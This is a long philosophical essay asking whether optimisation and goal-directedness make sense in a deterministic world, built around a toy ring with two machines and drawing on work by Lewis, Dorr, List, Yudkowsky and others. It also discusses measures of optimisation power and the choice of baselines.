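# Whether Optimisation and Goal-Directedness Require Counterfactual Alternatives in a Deterministic World

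## What is puzzling about steering when only one future can happen?

An optimiser is a system that steers towards some outcomes and away from others, as a thermostat steers a room towards a set temperature. People usually explain steering by saying that the system brings about one outcome where others might have occurred. This explanation is hard to reconcile with determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time, so that only one future can follow from the actual past. Philosophers have long asked what determinism implies for human choice. Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI safety theory that tries to define agents and goals, face a version of this problem with optimisation. They have no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, according to *Defining optimization*, a web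 page on the problem.

### Two machines and a ring

Eight cells, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise, form a ring, and a token sits on one of them. One of two machines moves it, one cell at a time. The seeker moves the token to cell 4 by the shorter route and rests there. (From cell 0 both routes are equally long, and it goes clockwise.) The counter moves the token three cells clockwise and stops.

Put the token on cell 1 and the seeker takes it through 1, 2, 3, 4. So does the counter. Put it on cell 6 and the seeker takes it through 6, 5, 4, while the counter takes it through 6, 7, 0, 1. The full list of starts looks like this:

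| Token starts on | Seeker leaves it on | Counter leaves it on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |

Now suppose that each machine runs only once, from cell 1. The token makes the same journey in both cases, yet it is still natural to say that the seeker was taking the token to cell 4 and that the counter merely left it there. The support for saying so comes from the other seven rows of the table, which describe runs that never happened. If the difference between aiming and not aiming lies in those runs, what fact about the actual world makes it true that only the seeker was aiming?

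The two machines differ inside, even though their tokens travel alike. The seeker must have some part that responds to the cell under the token, and the counter must have some part that keeps track of the moves left. But a lever counts as "the part that checks for cell 4" only because of how it would behave on cells 5, 6 and 7, which the token never visits. The lever's shape determines that behaviour only in combination with the laws.

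How much the laws can contribute depends on what laws are. Hoefer (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, contrasts the usual picture, on which laws make things happen, with the view of John Earman and David Lewis that laws are the best summary of everything that happens. On the usual picture, a law can cover cell 6 whether or not a token ever starts there. This is harder to establish on the summary view. If a world contained only one journey from cell 1 to cell 4, "go to cell 4" and "go three cells on" would summarise it equally well. But the real world contains many other levers, and a summary that covers them all may well imply something about this one.

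### State, law and what would have happened

A state is the complete condition of a system at one moment. Given how the seeker works, its state is just the token's cell. The counter's state also includes the number of moves left, because a token on cell 4 stays there if no moves remain but goes on to cell 6 if two remain.

In a small model like this one, a law is a rule that takes each state to the next. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* uses the standard mathematical setting of a dynamical system, which consists of a set of states and such a rule. The seeker's rule adds one to the cell number on cells 0 to 3, subtracts one on cells 5 to 7, and leaves cell 4 alone. The counter's rule adds one to the cell number (counting 8 as 0) and subtracts one from the number of moves remaining, until there are none. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a given start. Because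 the rule is deterministic, each state has exactly one trajectory.

Both machines are deterministic, so from cell 6 the counter is as certain to reach cell 1 as the seeker is to reach cell 4. The seeker differs in that it also converges, as the column of fours in the table shows. This convergence can look like fate, which Hoefer distinguishes from determinism. Fatalism holds that certain events will occur whatever anyone does, because a god or some built-in purpose of the universe guarantees them. Determinism guarantees an event only through the particular earlier state that leads to it.

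Determinism also doesn't imply predictability. Hoefer explains that no intelligence inside a world like ours could compute that world's whole future, and that finite predictors fail on chaotic systems even over short periods. The ring is easy to predict, but the puzzle would remain even if nobody could predict it.

Determinism, as defined here, requires only that the present fix the future. Many physical theories, if they are deterministic at all, also fix the past from the present. The seeker's rule does not, because once the token rests on cell 4, we cannot tell from its position where it began.

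A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. The case for calling the seeker goal-directed seems to rest on counterfactuals such as "Had the token started on cell 6, the seeker would have brought it to cell 4." Determinism makes these claims awkward, as Dorr (2016) shows in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* using the example of blinking while reading a sentence. Under determinism, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail exactly how often you blinked. If you had blinked once more, the past or the laws would have had to differ, though it is natural to think that both would have been the same. The same problem arises if we suppose that the hand that set the token on cell 1 had set it on cell 6 instead.

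Such claims may still be meaningful. Dorr points out that people who understand a description of a simple deterministic world, such as one with dominoes and a bell, judge quite well which dominoes would ring the bell if they fell.

We can also check some counterfactuals by experiment. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, an essay about electrical circuits, treats such questions as physically grounded because one can swap the resistor and see what happens. It holds that the choice of which questions to ask is mainly up to the modeller. With the ring, one can move the token to cell 6. But that produces a new actual run, and the claim about the old run still concerns something that did not occur. The new run is good evidence for that claim only if the machine has not changed in the meantime.

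### What counts as optimisation, and what as having a goal

In its most minimal sense, optimisation is a process in which a system's state moves up some ordering of states. Altair illustrates this with space probes that land on a cratered planet and roll downhill. If we rank states by how low the probe lies, each probe moves up the ranking as it descends. This does not require anyone to prefer the bottom of the crater or any agent to represent it. On the ring, we can rank cells by closeness to cell 4: cell 4 first, then 3 and 5 together, then 2 and 6, then 1 and 7, and cell 0 last. On the journey from cell 1, the token moves up this ranking at every step, whichever machine is moving it.

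So the bare definition does not yet separate the seeker from the counter. It is also too broad, because any trajectory counts as optimisation if its actual end is declared the target. If we instead rank the cells by closeness to cell 1, the counter's run from cell 6 becomes a steady climb up the ordering. *Defining optimization* lists this as a difficulty that a good definition has to clear up, though not one that seriously threatens the project. Part of the dispute is whether optimisation requires anything more than movement up an ordering, and if so, what.

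Goal-directedness is acting for an outcome rather than merely producing it. Both machines produce a token on cell 4 when they start from cell 1. Only the seeker seems to act for that result, and even this is open to doubt because the seeker is so simple. Altair distinguishes optimisation from agency for this reason. In his usage, rolling probes optimise but are not agents. Flint makes a similar distinction in *The ground of optimization*, where a tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, while a robot with the goal of moving a ball to a certain spot is both.

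### What it is, how much there is, and how to tell

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish what optimisation is, how much of it is happening, and how an observer could find out. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

The amount of optimisation can be measured in bits, where each bit stands for a halving of probability. If all eight cells are equally likely resting places, the chance of doing at least as well as cell 4, ranked by closeness to it, is one in eight, so reaching it counts as three bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) works through measures of this kind, beginning with one that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed. Starting from cell 1, the seeker and the counter both score three bits, because the measure depends only on where the token ended up and on the assumed probabilities. A commenter on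 that post compares the measure to length, arguing that an object has a length, but "a thing that has length" is a poor definition of an object.

The need to choose probabilities revives the original puzzle. The token did land on cell 4, and in that sense, as Altair remarks, the outcome had probability 1 and there was nothing to push against. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises the natural worry that a strong enough predictor is never surprised by an optimiser's success, which would make optimisation a feature of someone's map of the world rather than of the world itself. Participants in the 2023 discussion disagreed over whether anything would still count as an optimiser to someone with full knowledge.

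Someone who watches a single run from cell 1 cannot tell the seeker from the counter by the token's path. They have to start the token elsewhere or look inside the machine. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) use both approaches on a far more complicated system, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They note that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They gave the model grids of 7 to 15 cells a side as text, had it move to a goal square, and compared its moves with the best available ones.

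Mirroring the grid, rotating it, transposing it or swapping start and goal made no statistically significant difference to any of the measures. The other rows of the ring's table would supply the same kind of evidence. But a key with no door to open did distract the model. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. It is hard to tell from this whether the model had a slight interest in keys or was just bad at ignoring them.

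The researchers then used probes, which are decoders that try to read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the model's own position and the goal's location. Arghal and colleagues want both behavioural and internal evidence because behaviour alone can mislead. An agent may have the goal but fail because it lacks the skill, or it may succeed because success happens to serve some other goal.

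### The answers on offer

The question here is what goals are, not whether anyone deserves praise or blame. The two are easy to confuse because whether a person could have done otherwise is also central to debates about responsibility. In a Frankfurt case, for instance, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot had she decided against it. Philosophers use such cases to argue that she is responsible even though she could not have done otherwise. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan puts a Go player in Alice's place and asks only whether the player is optimising for a win. A person's view on whether determinism rules out blame does not settle whether they should believe that the seeker aims at cell 4.

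There are four main proposals about what the seeker's aim would consist in:

- A system optimises to the extent that the outcome ranks higher than one would expect if the system were absent or idle, an expectation that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* expresses as a default distribution.
- A system is goal-directed if it reaches the same target from many starts and despite disturbances on the way, which is close to how Flint defines an optimising system.
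- A goal is something that an agent represents or computes, and the alternatives are possibilities in the agent's own model, a view in the spirit of the essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*.
- A goal belongs to the description with which an observer predicts a system, so that goal-directedness indicates how well a formal model fits the system and is no objective measure, as Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue.

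## What alternatives can a deterministic world contain?

Most of these proposals compare what a system does with something that did not happen, such as the machine sitting idle, a different starting state or an option that nobody took. Under determinism, it is unclear what the system's behaviour is being compared with. People use the word "alternative" for at least five different things, and sometimes rely on a sixth that involves no counterfactual.

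### Six things called alternatives

Suppose that a machine has just taken the token from cell 1 to cell 4. The alternatives to that run might be any of the following:

- Another initial state under the same laws. The token starts on cell 6 and the machine's rule does the rest. The seeker has eight such histories, one for each cell, and all of them are lawful.
- A local departure from the laws. The token starts on cell 1 and moves to cell 2, but then jumps to cell 6 although the rule requires cell 3. After that the rule applies again. The seeker takes the token through 5 to 4. The counter, if the jump didn't use up a move, still has two left and takes it to cell 0.
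- An intervention on one variable. In a model of the counter, we set the cell to 6 and leave both the number of moves remaining and the rule as they are. The token ends up on the same cell as it does after the jump, but the model treats the change as coming from outside.
- A possibility left open by ignorance. Someone who hasn't looked at the ring may give each cell one chance in eight of holding the token. When she looks, seven of those possibilities disappear, although nothing on the ring has changed.
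- Several microstates in one macrostate. A microstate is a complete physical state, and a macrostate is a class of such states that a coarser description treats as one. If we record only the token's cell, "the counter's token is on cell 4" covers a counter with no moves left, whose token stays there, and a counter with two moves left, whose token goes on to cell 5.
- Actual variation. Someone builds eight seekers and starts each on a different cell, or runs one seeker from a different cell on each of eight days. All eight runs really happen.

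Removing one of these kinds of alternative can leave the others in place, though they are easily confused. Telling an observer where the token is removes the possibilities that her ignorance left open, but it doesn't change a row of eight seekers. Recording the counter's remaining moves removes the ambiguity in the coarser description. Neither piece of information changes what the seeker would have done from cell 6, if there is a fact about that.

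### The past or the laws

Dorr turns the puzzle about blinking into an argument by adding the premise that whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. Suppose you did not blink. If the early history and the laws would have been the same had you blinked, then everything they entail would still have been true, including that you did not blink. It follows that if you had blinked, you would not have blinked.

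We could accept this absurd result and give up on counterfactuals in deterministic worlds, but Dorr thinks our skill with the dominoes counts against this. We could also deny that consequences carry over. There are real doubts about that principle when the supposition is impossible ("if I were a poached egg") or when there are infinitely many premises, but the argument about blinking needs only a possible supposition and finitely many premises. The remaining options are to reject the assumption about the laws or the one about the past.

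Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, allows alternatives that slightly violate the actual world's laws. He imagines a deterministic world in which Richard Nixon never presses the nuclear button, although the button works and nobody could stop the attack once it began. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. On Lewis's theory, a counterfactual is true when some world where both the "if" part and the "then" part are true is more similar to the actual world than any world where only the "if" part is true. Critics objected that the theory would wrongly make the Nixon counterfactual false, because a world in which he presses the button but the signal dies in the wire seems more similar to the actual, peaceful world than a world in ruins does.

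Lewis replies by working out what kind of similarity our judgements require. In one world, history matches the actual one until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in violation of the laws, and everything afterwards is lawful, including the war. In a second world, nothing ever violates a law, so the world differs from the actual one throughout the past. In a third, a second tiny violation stops the signal, but Nixon's fingerprints stay on the button and the wire is slightly warm. In a fourth, a huge and varied set of violations removes even those traces, so the future matches the actual one perfectly.

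Lewis needs the world with the single small violation to count as the most similar. He therefore gives first priority to avoiding large, widespread violations, second to matching the actual facts perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and third to avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity, such as the absence of a war, counts for little or nothing. He calls a violation a "miracle", but it violates the laws of the actual world, not those of the world where it happens. The world where Nixon's extra neurons fire has slightly different laws, which allow the firing.

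On the ring, this recipe keeps the token's move from cell 1 to cell 2, puts it on cell 6 by a small miracle, and lets the machine run. It also rules out what Lewis calls back-tracking, which is inferring a different past from a different present. Suppose that the person who sets up the ring always uses a counter when she starts the token on cell 6. A back-tracking argument would conclude that if the token had started there, the machine would have been a counter, and the token would have ended on cell 1. Lewis accepts that some conversations invite this reasoning but denies that we ordinarily read counterfactuals that way. To find out what this seeker was doing, we have to keep the same machine when we change the token's position.

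Lewis uses the same theory to explain why the future seems open and the past does not. He thinks the openness of the future is just the fact that later events depend counterfactually on present ones, while earlier events normally do not. This asymmetry arises because one small miracle is enough to make two histories diverge, but making them converge again would require correcting every trace of the divergence, including fingerprints, memories and light waves. Lewis concedes that a world containing a single atom would have no such asymmetry. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that thermodynamically irreversible processes also prevent the analysis from yielding the asymmetry in many ordinary cases.

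If Elga is right, Lewis has not explained why we may hold the past fixed. But the claim about cell 6 doesn't depend much on that explanation, because we can stipulate that the past stays as it was until just before the change. Lewis rejects this rule as a general theory but thinks it works well in ordinary cases.

Dorr holds that if you had blinked, the laws would still have held, and the world would have been at least slightly different at every earlier time. Lewis had doubted that these differences would stay small. If they didn't, we would know far too little about the altered past to judge which counterfactuals are true. But the growth of tiny differences can also help Dorr's view, because a tiny difference long ago might then have been enough to produce a blink today. His view needs a difference that stays too small to matter until shortly before the blink.

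The two views will usually agree about steering, since both let the actual rule run after the change. They differ if the ring is the whole world. Wherever the token starts, the seeker's rule puts it on cell 2, 3, 4 or 5 after two moves. No lawful history has it on cell 6 at that point, so someone who insists on keeping the ring's laws cannot consider that case. A miracle could put the token there, and so could a hand if the world contains more than the ring.

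### Interventions and the edge of a system

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward are leading advocates of an approach that describes a system by structural equations. Each equation fixes the value of one variable, often from the values of others. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The equations can be fully deterministic, and the approach does not refer to miracles or altered pasts.

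*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* supplies a good example in the form of a 1,000-ohm resistor that someone connects to a 1-volt supply. Two equations describe the circuit:

voltage = 1 volt

current = voltage ÷ 1,000 ohms

The current is therefore 1 milliamp. If we set the voltage to 2 volts, the current rises to 2 milliamps. If we instead set the current to 2 milliamps, for example by swapping in a 500-ohm resistor, the voltage stays at 1 volt, because its equation does not include the current.

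Now connect the original resistor to a supply that holds the current constant:

current = 1 milliamp

voltage = current × 1,000 ohms

The readings are the same as before, 1 volt and 1 milliamp, but swapping in the 500-ohm resistor now halves the voltage and leaves the current unchanged. As with the seeker and the counter when both start from cell 1, the same thing happens in both circuits, and they differ only in what would happen under other conditions.

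Woodward adds that an intervention must override the variable's usual causes and must not affect the outcome except through that variable. A hand that moves the counter's token to cell 6 meets both conditions. If the hand also changes the number of remaining moves from three to five, it fails the second condition, because the token's final cell will then reflect both changes.

Deleting an equation makes physical sense only if something outside the model can set the variable that the equation determined, as the hand does for the ring. We could add an equation for the hand's movements, but then an intervention on the hand would have to come from outside the larger model. Nothing is outside a model of the whole universe, so someone who wants to suppose a change there has to go back to miracles or different histories. It also matters where one draws the boundary. *Is Causality in the Map or the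 Territory?* points out that the resistor alone does not settle whether voltage causes current, because the answer depends on the supply. If we draw the boundary around the token alone, every move the seeker makes counts as interference from outside.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) gives a physical reason to take this reliance on a boundary seriously. Ismael considers a box with a red light and a green light, built to do the opposite of whatever prediction it is told. Such a box is easy to make under deterministic laws. What happens if a being inside the same world, which knows enough to predict everything, has to tell the box its prediction?

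Ismael answers that no being inside the world could have the knowledge it would need. In a Newtonian universe, the laws allow any collection of past events, however large, to be followed by some later event or not, because there could always be one more thing exerting a force. The collection fixes the future only together with the fact that there are no other events. Special relativity doesn't help because, even though nothing can travel faster than light, anything even slightly in your future can depend on events too far away to have affected you yet.

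The world as a whole may be deterministic even though a description of the seeker and its token alone does not guarantee that the token will reach cell 4, since a magnet might interfere. The ring still has only one future, because there either is a magnet nearby or there isn't. A perturbation can nevertheless be lawful, because the seeker's rule only summarises what the machine does when left alone and is not a law of nature. A jump to cell 6 after two moves breaks the rule, but in a world with different surroundings it could be an ordinary physical event.

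### When a coarser description leaves several futures open

List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, looks for alternatives that require no change to the agent's situation, if that situation is described at the right level. He grants that only one future is physically possible at any time. But our best theories of human action describe people using states coarser than arrangements of atoms. He calls these agential states, and many different physical states can realise the same agential state.

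In List's model, each physical state has a corresponding agential state, and different physical states can share the same one. Physical determinism means that any two possible physical histories that match up to some time match forever. Two agential histories can still match up to some time and then diverge, because they can start from different physical states that share an agential state. An action is possible for the agent if it occurs in some agential history that matches the actual one so far. By this definition, a person in a deterministic world can have several actions open to her.

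The counter illustrates this, though it is not an agent. If we record only the token's cell, a counter that starts on cell 1 with three moves left produces the record 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4. With five moves left, it produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The records match through cell 4 and then diverge, even though the full rule is deterministic. At the level of cells, then, the token can either stay on cell 4 or move on.

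The seeker seems to be aiming at something, but it has no openness of this kind, because its cell fixes everything that follows. The machine that doesn't seem to be aiming at anything has several possible futures at this level of description. This is not an objection to List, who is writing about free will. He insists that someone with free will must be able to do something else in the very situation she is in. It isn't enough that she would have succeeded if she had tried, since that could be true of someone whose obsession makes her incapable of trying. Steering seems to require a suitable response to each of many different situations, which is nearly the opposite. A seeker that might go either way from cell 6 would be worse at steering.

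Critics doubt that List has shown that even people could do otherwise. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, starts from assumptions he thinks List is committed to and builds a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical details are relevant to what an agent can do. These critics dispute whether we may ignore facts that the coarser description leaves out. For example, anyone who knows that the counter has no moves left will find it odd to say that the token could still reach cell 5.

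*No Easy Compatibilism* explains why the approach is still attractive. The usual ways of reconciling determinism with the ability to do otherwise require denying either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and many philosophers find both options unacceptable.

### Would chance help?

The difficulty may come from assuming determinism, since genuine physical chance might provide real alternatives. In the doctoral thesis *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues that modern physics does not support the view that earlier conditions settle our choices in advance.

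Suppose a third machine, the drifter, moves the token three times, and a truly random process picks the direction before each move. Starting from cell 1, the token has a one in eight chance each of ending on cell 4 or cell 6, and a three in eight chance each of ending on cell 0 or cell 2. Suppose it ends on cell 4. The other three cells were possible outcomes in as strong a sense as one could want, since the same past and the same laws allowed them. Yet the drifter was not steering the token to cell 4. The token got there by luck, whereas with the seeker it had no chance of ending anywhere else.

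An unrealised chance outcome is another result that the same start could have produced. To tell whether a machine is steering, we need to know what it would do from a different start or after a push, and we can't learn that from the drifter's other outcomes from cell 1. A machine that moves partly at random can still steer, for example by going the right way nine times in ten from every cell. But it steers because its moves depend on where the token is, and the randomness only makes it less reliable.

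Philosophers have reached similar conclusions about human choice. List and Rabinowicz (2014), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, report a widespread view that free choices must be "intentionally endorsed, not just indeterministically picked". Potter responds to the same worry, that choices nothing settles in advance are mere luck, by trying to show that agents also have enough control over which of the open actions they take. Lewis holds that indeterminism is neither necessary nor sufficient for an open future. He notes that if quantum mechanics gives us reason to think one present could lead to several futures, it gives us equally good reason to think several pasts could have led to that present.

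Chance could matter to steering indirectly, as one source of actual variation, though shaking with a deterministic cause would work just as well. If the table under the ring shakes at random, the token will sometimes land on cell 6, and we can watch how the seeker responds.

### Are the alternatives only in the map?

A more radical response is that alternatives exist only in people's models of the world. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a person making a decision to a passenger in a car who watches new scenery appear and mistakenly believes he is driving. According to the essay, deciding means finding out which possible world is the actual one. In the comments, its author describes counterfactuals as a feeling of possibility in an observer's mind. Of the six kinds of alternative, this view relies on possibilities left open by ignorance.

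In one of the essay's examples, two people who reason in exactly the same way must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. The essay lists only these two worlds and leaves out those in which the choices differ, because the two people reason alike and whatever one chose, the other would choose too. That reason looks like a claim about how they would respond, which is the kind of fact the essay was supposed to do without. A commenter raised a related difficulty by asking how one is meant to generate the list of possible worlds from a description of a world.

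Other commenters replied that real cars have steering wheels, which real drivers use, and that experiments can detect control systems in organisms and some machines, and can show that other things lack them. They also pointed out that something can be both in a model and in the world. The essay's author preferred to replace "exists" with "can usefully be modelled as", but by that standard counterfactuals exist too, since they are useful.

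The most constructive exchange was about levels of description. A commenter proposed that two levels are consistent if, whenever a complete state runs forward one step, the coarse rule allows the coarse description of the result. The commenter would then call the coarser states real causes. The essay's author accepted the idea and objected only to letting a single complete state lead to several coarse ones. The case for the seeker doesn't require that, because the claim that the seeker would have moved the token from cell 6 to cell 4 is about a different complete state, which also has only one future.

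*No Causation without Reification* extends the scepticism to all cause and effect, and holds that causality has never existed in the territory (the world itself, as opposed to anyone's map of it). John Wentworth's *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* is more moderate. A reader objected that saying we can swap the resistor is itself a counterfactual claim unless somebody actually swaps it. Wentworth agreed, and conceded that counterfactuals ultimately belong to the map. But he denied that this makes them very subjective, because a map has to match the territory to be useful, and this constrains counterfactuals much as it constrains probabilities.

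Another participant in that discussion wanted to abandon counterfactuals and ask what the system will do in a similar set-up if we make the change, rather than what it would have done. Wentworth answered that he was trying to explain agents who are themselves deterministic. Parents deciding whether to pay a ransom have to consider what will happen if they refuse, even if they are certain to pay. Someone else noted that we can use the same equation to answer both sorts of question, since it works the same way whether or not its input ever occurs.

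The proposal in effect replaces counterfactuals with actual variation. This works well for a seeker that people use every day, but less well for one that runs once, from cell 1, and is then destroyed. Because that machine has no other runs, we would have to look at the runs of similar machines. But its only run was just like a counter's, so to class it with the seekers we have to rely on its parts and the laws of nature.

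So the modeller chooses the question, but the machine and the laws determine the answer. Wentworth adds that some questions belong together because a small amount of information answers all of them. A few electrical properties are enough to answer any question about the voltages and currents in a circuit, but not to work out the number of protons in a wire. Similarly, the seeker's short rule answers the question "Where would the token end up?" for all eight starting cells, but it doesn't cover what would happen if someone bent the lever or set fire to the ring. An account of steering therefore has to specify which changes count, because the laws alone don't determine this.

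## Does measured optimisation disappear for an observer who knows everything?

Of the four proposals, the one that compares an outcome with a baseline is the easiest to turn into a number. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky builds the number from a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some way of saying how large a set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can simply count them. We take the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened, divide by the number of all outcomes, and apply a negative logarithm:

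optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes scores two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good, and a quarter is one half multiplied by itself. Taking the logarithm keeps the figures manageable when good outcomes are very rare. Yudkowsky points out that you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

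This formula gave both machines 3 bits for the run from cell 1 to cell 4 on the ring. It gives fewer bits if the token ends elsewhere: about 1.4 for cell 3 or 5, 0.7 for cell 2 or 6, 0.2 for cell 1 or 7, and 0 for cell 0.

Yudkowsky also interprets the figure as roughly how surprised you would be by so good an outcome if you assumed that no optimisation process was present, and he concludes that a high figure is strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we find an outcome worth 10 bits. An outcome that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without an optimiser, but it is still evidence against one, because an optimiser would have done far better. The objection is sound, but it applies to the inference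 Yudkowsky draws from the figure, not to the figure itself.

### Two different probabilities

Counting treats every outcome as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action:

optimisation power = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least this well)

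A score of two bits now means that the default chance of doing this well was a quarter. If an action could have several results, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each result given that action.

In the discussion under that post, Garrett Baker was sceptical of the whole approach. He argued that if optimisation is a kind of improbability, learning how an agent works ought to make its results less optimised. On that view, a programmer who writes an optimisation algorithm and knows where it will end up has not written an optimiser. When pressed, he said that if you know everything, nothing will ever be an optimiser.

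One commenter replied that Baker was using the wrong probability. For the seeker's run from cell 1, there are two calculations that we might do:

−log₂ P(at least as good, given everything about the actual run) = −log₂ 1 = 0 bits

−log₂ P(at least as good, given no optimiser and equally likely cells) = −log₂ ⅛ = 3 bits

The first figure measures how much a perfectly informed observer learns when the token reaches cell 4. It is zero, and would also be zero if she were watching the counter, the drifter or a falling rock. The second figure is based on a supposition she knows is false, but she can still calculate it. Knowing more about the seeker's levers doesn't change the result, because the levers aren't part of the calculation.

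The distinction also clarifies the common description of a strong optimiser as something that reliably hits a small target. If we measure a target's size by its probability, a target that an optimiser reliably hits is large under accurate beliefs, because its probability is close to 1. Cell 4 has probability 1 for anyone who knows the seeker. It can be small only under some other distribution, such as the default, so calling a target small makes sense only once we have said where that other distribution comes from.

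Baker was not persuaded. He said nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, and he doubted that anyone could develop an atomic theory from such a definition. His opponent gave the answer about length mentioned earlier, that a measure of optimisation need not define it. This seems right, but the definition his opponent had in mind was a system's state moving up an ordering, which does not distinguish the seeker from the counter either.

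Yudkowsky had already conceded something close to Baker's point on the separate question of whether it is useful to describe a thing as an optimiser. If a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by saying it wants to. A powerful enough mind might not need to talk about human aims either, because it could model our brains as moving parts. Yudkowsky calls this an epistemic criterion, meaning that it depends on what the describer can work out. Even if such a mind never needed the word "optimiser", the second calculation could still give 3 bits.

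One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that checkers no longer requires optimisation power, because a program that plays provably correct checkers can solve the game as deterministically as water runs downhill. Another replied that it would be very odd to call something an optimisation problem only until we solve it.

### The tidying robot

A second reply to Baker gave the example of somebody who builds a robot to tidy a room that can be either tidy or untidy. She is extremely confident that the room would be untidy without the robot, so she gives the tidy state a default probability of 1/2048. The robot tidies the room, which scores 11 bits. None of that score comes from doubt about the robot, which she may understand perfectly. If she becomes surer that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy and lowers the default probability to 1/4096, the score rises to 12 bits.

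So knowledge can increase measured optimisation, which is the reverse of what Baker predicted. Another participant in the discussion still saw no real difference between comparing the world with a counterfactual and resolving uncertainty. This person argued that the world goes only one way, and that someone with all the information knows the robot cleans the room. On this view, the counterfactuals that make up the baseline exist in the mind, so as we learn more they should move closer to the actual world until no optimisation power is left. The robot's defender answered that the baseline stays fixed, and that learning about the actual world can show it to be closer to that baseline or further away, so the score need not fall towards zero.

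The defender has the better argument here, but the observer in the example doesn't have complete knowledge. In a deterministic world, what would happen in the room without the robot is as settled as what happens with it, at least once we have specified the robot's absence in full detail. Suppose the observer also knows what would happen without the robot. If the room would have stayed untidy, the default probability of a tidy room is 0, and the negative logarithm of 0 is infinite. If a flatmate would have tidied it anyway, the probability is 1 and the score is 0 bits. For an observer who knows everything, the robot can still make a difference, but its score can only be zero or infinite, so it can't be 11 bits.

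The robot's defender noted in passing that we have to avoid probabilities of 0, as Bayesians normally do. This is good advice for people because they might be mistaken, so it doesn't help with an observer who is assumed to be infallible.

She can get a finite figure again by describing the default more coarsely. "This untidy room, with no robot in it" covers a huge number of microstates, and perhaps in one in 2,048 of them a draught blows the socks into the laundry basket. That proportion doesn't change when she learns which microstate is the actual one. She can therefore know everything and still measure 11 bits, provided she ignores some of what she knows when calculating the baseline. But she has to choose which facts to ignore and how to weight the remaining microstates, and neither choice follows from determinism.

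### Running the experiment instead

The robot's defender offered a third reply for anyone who objects to imagining other worlds, which is that the measurement can be treated as a controlled experiment. An experimenter sets up the messy room with the robot in it and records what happens, then sets up the room the same way without the robot and records what happens.

This removes the imagined world, since both runs take place, but it does not yield 11 bits. A single run without the robot gives one result, "untidy", and we would need many thousands of such runs to estimate a chance of 1 in 2,048. The runs would also have to differ, because in a deterministic world identical rooms produce identical results. The experimenter must decide whether to vary the draughts, the flatmates or the position of the socks, and how often each variation should occur. These are the same decisions as before, although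 she now makes them by setting up real rooms instead of imagining them.

She also has to decide what "without the robot" means. She might leave its place empty, leave it there switched off, or put a cheaper robot there. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, proposes making this choice explicit by fixing a reference agent and scoring other agents by how much better or worse they do. The reference agent can be one that never interferes, but it doesn't have to be. The post adds that a deterministic setting has no probabilities to use, and that the nearest substitute is how often the environment ends up in each state over the long run when paired with the reference agent.

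When the experiment is run on the ring without a machine, the token stays on cell 1. Both machines improve on this by the same amount, so the experiment shows that each made a difference, but not which was aiming at cell 4. To find that out, we would have to move the token.

### Choosing the baseline

How much depends on the baseline? Here are some possible scores for one and the same event, a journey from cell 1 that ends on cell 4:

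| Baseline | Default chance of ending on cell 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell is equally likely | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| The drifter moves the token instead | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| The counter moves the token instead | 1 | 0 bits |
| Nothing moves the token | 0 | infinite |
| Every cell and 1,016 equally likely floor tiles | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |

The third row is a problem for the claim that the seeker was optimising. The seeker achieved nothing when measured against the counter, and the same is true in reverse. The last row shows that adding outcomes can easily raise a score. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrated this with the laws of physics. If we list one outcome in which the laws hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways, then rank the first at the top, anything counts as a superb optimiser. The commenter concluded that we need probabilities for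 what would have happened anyway, and that people who try to do without them will make an equivalent choice without acknowledging it and call it objective.

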